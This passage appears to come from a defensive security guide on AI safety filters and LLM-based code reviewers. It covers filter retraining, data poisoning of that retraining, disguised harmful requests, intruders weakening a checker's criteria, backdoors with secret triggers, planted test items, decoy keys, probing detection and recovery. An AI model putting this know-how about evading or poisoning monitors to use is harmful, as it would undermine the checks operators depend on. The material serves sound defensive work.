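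An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. The filter's F1 score on requests that facilitate gambling rose from 52 before the updates began to 99 after the relevant one. Its scores on six general safety tests changed little.

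The update times start when staff confirm a failure, so they don't include the time an attack went unnoticed. Sangfor often learns of new types of harm from customers. It also searches for groups of unusual conversations, but the search only reports groups of at least 30. Someone who needs just one malicious pull request approved may never appear in such a group. Updates also gave limited protection against the next technique. The filter's score on harmful requests disguised as mathematical notation rose from 58 to 69 after five updates for other threats, then to 97 after the update for that technique.

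Like any retraining on past mistakes, the process gives attackers a chance to influence the filter. An attacker could send many harmful messages, hoping that staff mistake them for harmless ones and the next version lets them through. Another could make an ordinary topic look like an attack, so that the filter starts blocking honest users. The system turns about 30 examples into thousands of training samples, so a mistake in the examples can have a large effect.

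Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to make this kind of poisoning harder. It also trains every version from the original base model rather than the previous version, which makes it easy to discard a bad update and return to an earlier filter. But the training set includes data from all earlier rounds. If an operator discovers a poisoned batch, they also have to remove it from the training set, or the next version will learn from it again.

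### Noticing a break-in

An operator needs logs from the boundaries between programs to detect and investigate an intrusion. GitHub records network connections at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway that handles them. It also records some sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. The redesigned reviewer's sandbox should connect only to the model gateway, so any attempt to reach another address is a possible sign of an intrusion.

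Logs can become a source of stolen keys, as LiteLLM's faulty guardrail logs showed. A filter that searches for secrets will miss some, especially if an attacker has encoded them. It is safer to keep keys out of the programs that write detailed logs, and to record a key's identifier instead of the key. The logs should also go to a separate system where the review tool can add entries but not delete them. Otherwise an intruder could erase evidence, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

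Verdicts can be wrong even when the logs look normal, and reading a random sample of approved content rarely reveals attacks when they are uncommon. In the earlier example, a tool that checked a million items passed 50 attacks and 989,010 good items. A random sample of 1,000 passed items would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one attack.

The operator can learn more by regularly submitting bad items of its own. If the checker normally catches all of these planted items, and an intruder changes its criteria so that it misses 10% of them, then 29 planted items give a 95% chance of at least one miss, by the formula for repeated attempts. Each type of fault needs its own items, because an intruder may change how the checker treats only one type. The items also have to look like real submissions, or the intruder can make an exception for them. Planted items will not reveal a backdoor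 that responds to a secret signal.

A decoy can reveal an intruder more directly. An operator can leave a key in the sandbox that grants no access but sends an alert when someone uses it. Munirathinam's system similarly offers the model decoy tools that no legitimate task requires. It also monitors for probing. In one test, ten submissions from one source scored 0.65, below the blocking threshold of 0.70. The system then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its next submission, which scored 0.63, while a submission with the same score from another source still passed. Like other monitoring for probing, this can penalise honest developers who revise and resubmit.

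Such mistakes are one reason to let people appeal to a human reviewer, who should examine the content before reading the AI's verdict. Appeals take a lot of work: if a tenth of the 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example led to appeals and each took 15 minutes, staff would need about 250 hours. Appeals also reveal only the checker's false alarms, since nobody appeals against an undeserved approval. An operator who retrains the checker on successful appeals has to verify them carefully, because attackers can appeal too.

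### Recovering after a break-in

The operator first has to stop the tool from posting verdicts and remove the intruder's access. Then the operator can replace every key that the affected programs could read. If the keys are replaced earlier, an intruder who still has access can steal the new ones. In the redesigned reviewer, the repository keys expire within an hour, so the operator needs to replace only the provider's key and the app's private key, and only if the intruder could reach the programs that hold them.

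Staff should then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. This test would have shown LiteLLM that its leaked master key was still active.

Before restarting the tool, the operator has to restore the model, criteria and thresholds from copies made before the break-in and identify which past verdicts the intruder could have changed. The search for those verdicts has to start from the earliest possible time of entry, which may be well before anyone noticed the problem, as it was at ICLR.

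The operator can repeat the affected reviews with the restored checker and compare the results, using the code fingerprints to confirm that the versions match. Some verdicts will change by chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave an LLM judge the same prompt more than once, its labels differed in 4.7% of pairs. At that rate, 470 of 10,000 repeated verdicts would differ without any tampering. Running each changed case several more times would filter out many of these chance differences, and people could examine the rest.

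The operator should first recheck approvals that led to a merge, because that code may already be running. If the restored checker now finds a serious fault, the operator has to tell the customer at once, even if it can't determine whether the intruder changed the verdict or the checker missed the fault the first time.
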